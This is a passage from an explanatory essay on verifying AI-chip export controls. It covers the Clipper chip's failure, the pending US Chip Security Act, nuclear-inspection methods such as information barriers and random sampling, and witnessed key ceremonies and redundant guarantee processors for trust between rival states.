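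Few critics of the Clipper chip changed their minds, because most objected to the government having the keys at all. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after hearing what it did. The encryption method was also secret. Five outside cryptographers whom the government allowed to examine it found no weakness, but everyone else had to trust their findings.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in another part of the design. Each call began with a block of data that let police identify the chip and recover the key for that call. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to confirm that the block was genuine. Such a checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a caller could try random blocks until the other phone accepted one, which took less than an hour on average. The call would then be encrypted as usual, but the block would be useless to the police.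 Nobody in the vault could have noticed this flaw, just as witnesses of the first Zcash ceremony couldn't have noticed the mistake in the paper behind it.

Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the administration gave up on the chip within a few years. The phones were expensive and free encryption software was available, so the chip's failure doesn't prove that witnessing is useless. But it does show that careful handling of keys won't win over people who reject the key holder. One government held both halves of every Clipper key, which would have made the chip even harder to sell abroad. In the invented chip example, by contrast, a buyer's own government could be one of the five rule signers.

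### The law in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, no US law required AI chips to report their location, but Congress was close to passing one. Congress usually attaches such measures to the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, Senator Banks's office said in *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The House passed its own defence bill, H.R. 8800, on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). In late August, conservative groups were still urging House leaders to accept the Senate's chip measures, according to Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026).

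On 3 December, Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that leaders of both chambers had by then agreed to include all three bills in the defence bill. The Chip Security Act was therefore very likely to be in it, but its wording could still change. The final text was due within days and wasn't yet public on 4 December.

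The best guide to that wording is the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip has been illegally diverted. It could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and the listed examples include "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, reads this as letting the department choose just one of about four methods. Newsroom America similarly lists inspections, company declarations and timed signals as alternatives.

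The Act wouldn't create any new key for witnesses to watch. If the department chose inspections, people could count the chips. If it chose timed signals, a chip would sign its answers with a private key, but James Petrie, a flexHEG researcher, told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the key needed. A ceremony could cover the maker's certifying key, as described earlier, but the quoted wording doesn't require one. The Act also doesn't need rule signers or licences, and Transformer notes that it doesn't require a kill switch or a back door.

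Lay witnesses might be more useful at the inspections. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them, as the smuggler in Malaysia did. If inspectors instead had a one in 30 chance of arriving on any day, chips missing for 60 days would escape notice only 13% of the time. Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. As with ballots, if 5% of a data centre's chips were missing, checking 59 randomly chosen places in the racks would reveal it 95% of the time. A witness could roll dice to choose the places, then read the serial numbers.

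Even a perfect inspection would not detect a Chinese company using chips over the internet while they stay in Malaysia. Congress has addressed remote use in a separate measure, the AI Overwatch Act, which would also bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

### How nuclear inspectors work with hosts they distrust

Witnesses from a rival state face the same problem as nuclear inspectors, who want proof that a country is dismantling a real warhead while the host wants to hide how the warhead works. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear states to help non-nuclear states build weapons, so inspectors from non-nuclear states mustn't learn too much about the warhead's design.

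Britain and Norway began working on this problem together in 2007. In a June 2009 exercise they swapped roles. Norway played the nuclear-armed host, and British staff played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. A piece of radioactive cobalt stood in for the warhead. The inspectors followed it through a mock dismantlement using seals, cameras and radiation detectors, and the host decided how close they could get.

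The two countries also designed an information barrier, a box that measures radiation and shows only whether the result meets an agreed standard. The inspectors may suspect that the box always shows a green light, and the host may suspect that it secretly records the measurements. Building it together from simple parts helps, because each side can examine the design. Joint custody also helps, because both sides seal the equipment between uses and neither can open it without the other noticing.

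Random choice protects against tampering that happened before the seals went on. Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes, and the inspectors randomly choose one to use and five to take home and dismantle. The box they use stays with the host, since it may contain secret measurements. If the host had doctored one box, the inspectors would have a 10% chance of using it and a 50% chance of taking it home. Doctoring three would reduce the host's chance of success to 5%, because the inspectors would probably take home at least one of the other two.

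The earlier proposal to pick an HSM by rolling a die would work the same way between rivals, who could examine the spares in their own laboratories. But an information barrier has to work for only a few minutes, while an HSM may have to protect a key for years. The witnesses would also have to return to check their seals.

Nuclear inspectors face another problem that applies to chips. Seals can show that the dismantled object is the one that arrived, but not that it was a warhead. Similarly, a witness can follow an HSM from its bag to the safe without knowing whether its manufacturer tampered with it.

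Britain and Norway are close allies, so their exercise tested the procedures themselves more than how they would work between hostile states. Attempts between rivals have made less progress. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on similar equipment from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into service.

Mauricio Baker is nevertheless fairly optimistic in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). After reviewing three types of nuclear agreement, Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying rules on AI chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. States would first need secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a basic inspection system, even an incomplete one, that they could expand quickly in a crisis. Regular witnessed ceremonies could be part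 of such a system, because officials from rival states would get used to working together before much depended on their cooperation.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and four co-authors (2025), describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on separate devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as protected whistleblowers. If each method had an independent 30% chance of exposing a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance. A ceremony mainly protects the methods that rely on keys. An engineer who reports a secret data centre could expose a violation even if someone had stolen every key.

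### What if buyers reject the control itself?

Witnessing could make an unwelcome control look more acceptable than it is. If one government held every rule-signing key, it could invite respected foreigners to watch the key ceremony and then present their statements as evidence of international support, even though they had confirmed only that nobody seemed to copy the keys. The government could still shut down a buyer's chips, but a buyer who objected to this might now sound unreasonable.

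It would be wrong for organisers to answer this with a better ceremony.

 

The remedy is to give a state its own key and a veto, so that it could block any new rule even if all the other signers' witnesses were lying. But witnesses can't reassure a buyer who fears being cut off when another signer refuses to renew the firmware. The permanent basic rules discussed earlier would do more to address that fear.

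Limiting what the control can do also helps. A chip that only answers timed signals can't shut itself down on command, but its maker could add that function later in a firmware update. Buyers already face this risk, because Nvidia's chips check firmware for Nvidia's signature. A foreign data centre therefore depends on a key held by one American company, which has to obey US law. If Nvidia published every firmware version in a log with cosigners in several countries, and its chips ran only logged versions, it couldn't secretly send one buyer a version with an off-switch. Even a buyer who opposes all government control of chips would be better off than today.

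Sales figures won't show whether any of this has convinced buyers, because a cloud company that installs Fleet Intelligence may have nowhere else to buy comparable chips. Transformer raises the possibility that tracking will drive buyers to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, but adds that these are still far behind in quality and scale.

### What if a state distrusts every witness it didn't choose?

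A state has good reason to ignore witnesses who would approve anything. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's operator swapped the firmware file before signing it. A witness from the operator's own ministry would sign whether or not the file was swapped, so the government would learn nothing from the signature. If the government's own witness would notice and report a swap 86% of the time, the rate for the best-prompted voters in Ann Arbor, the government could lower its estimate from 50% to about 12% once that witness signed. The witness still couldn't rule out a doctored HSM.

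Letting every state choose its own witness is therefore better than searching for people whom everyone trusts. The host may still object to particular people. Countries can refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones. An agreement on chips could let a host reject individual witnesses, but limit how often it does so and preserve each country's right to send one.

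A state that wants to leave the agreement could also claim to distrust the witnesses, much as Russia accused the OSCE's election observers of bias. Better evidence wouldn't change that state's position, but it could help other governments judge the accusation, especially if the state's own witness had signed a statement that every hash matched.

Redundant components reduce the need to trust any side's witnesses. With the paired guarantee processors described earlier, each bloc relies on the processor it made. A third processor, from a country outside both blocs, would make sabotage harder. The table assumes that each processor has an independent 10% chance of letting forbidden work through and a 5% chance of failing or being sabotaged.

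| Guarantee processors | Forbidden work gets through | Device stops when it shouldn't |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 5% |
| Two, which must agree | 1% | 9.8% |
| Three, of which any two must agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The third processor greatly reduces false stops but makes misuse somewhat easier, because any two of the suppliers could collude. It also adds cost, and the blocs would have to agree on a third supplier.

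Data-centre owners may worry that a rival's processor will leak their models. A single dishonest processor can't hide secrets in the device's outputs if the device releases only those that match exactly across its processors. ECDSA's random numbers would make two honest processors produce different signatures, and a dishonest processor could hide data in its signatures. The engineers should therefore choose a signature method that always gives the same result for the same key and file.

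A hidden connection inside the shared enclosure could bypass all the guarantee processors at once. Inspectors from rival states could check for such a connection with the method used in nuclear verification, choosing devices at random and taking some home to dismantle, if the maker were willing to expose its designs.

US export policy is moving in the opposite direction, since Congress is about to bar sales of the best chips to China. Redundant components might still be possible under such a ban, because only the guarantee processors would have to cross the border. China and the United States could each send processors for use in the other's devices. Each government would then have to let a rival's hardware into its most valuable data centres, which neither has shown any sign of accepting.
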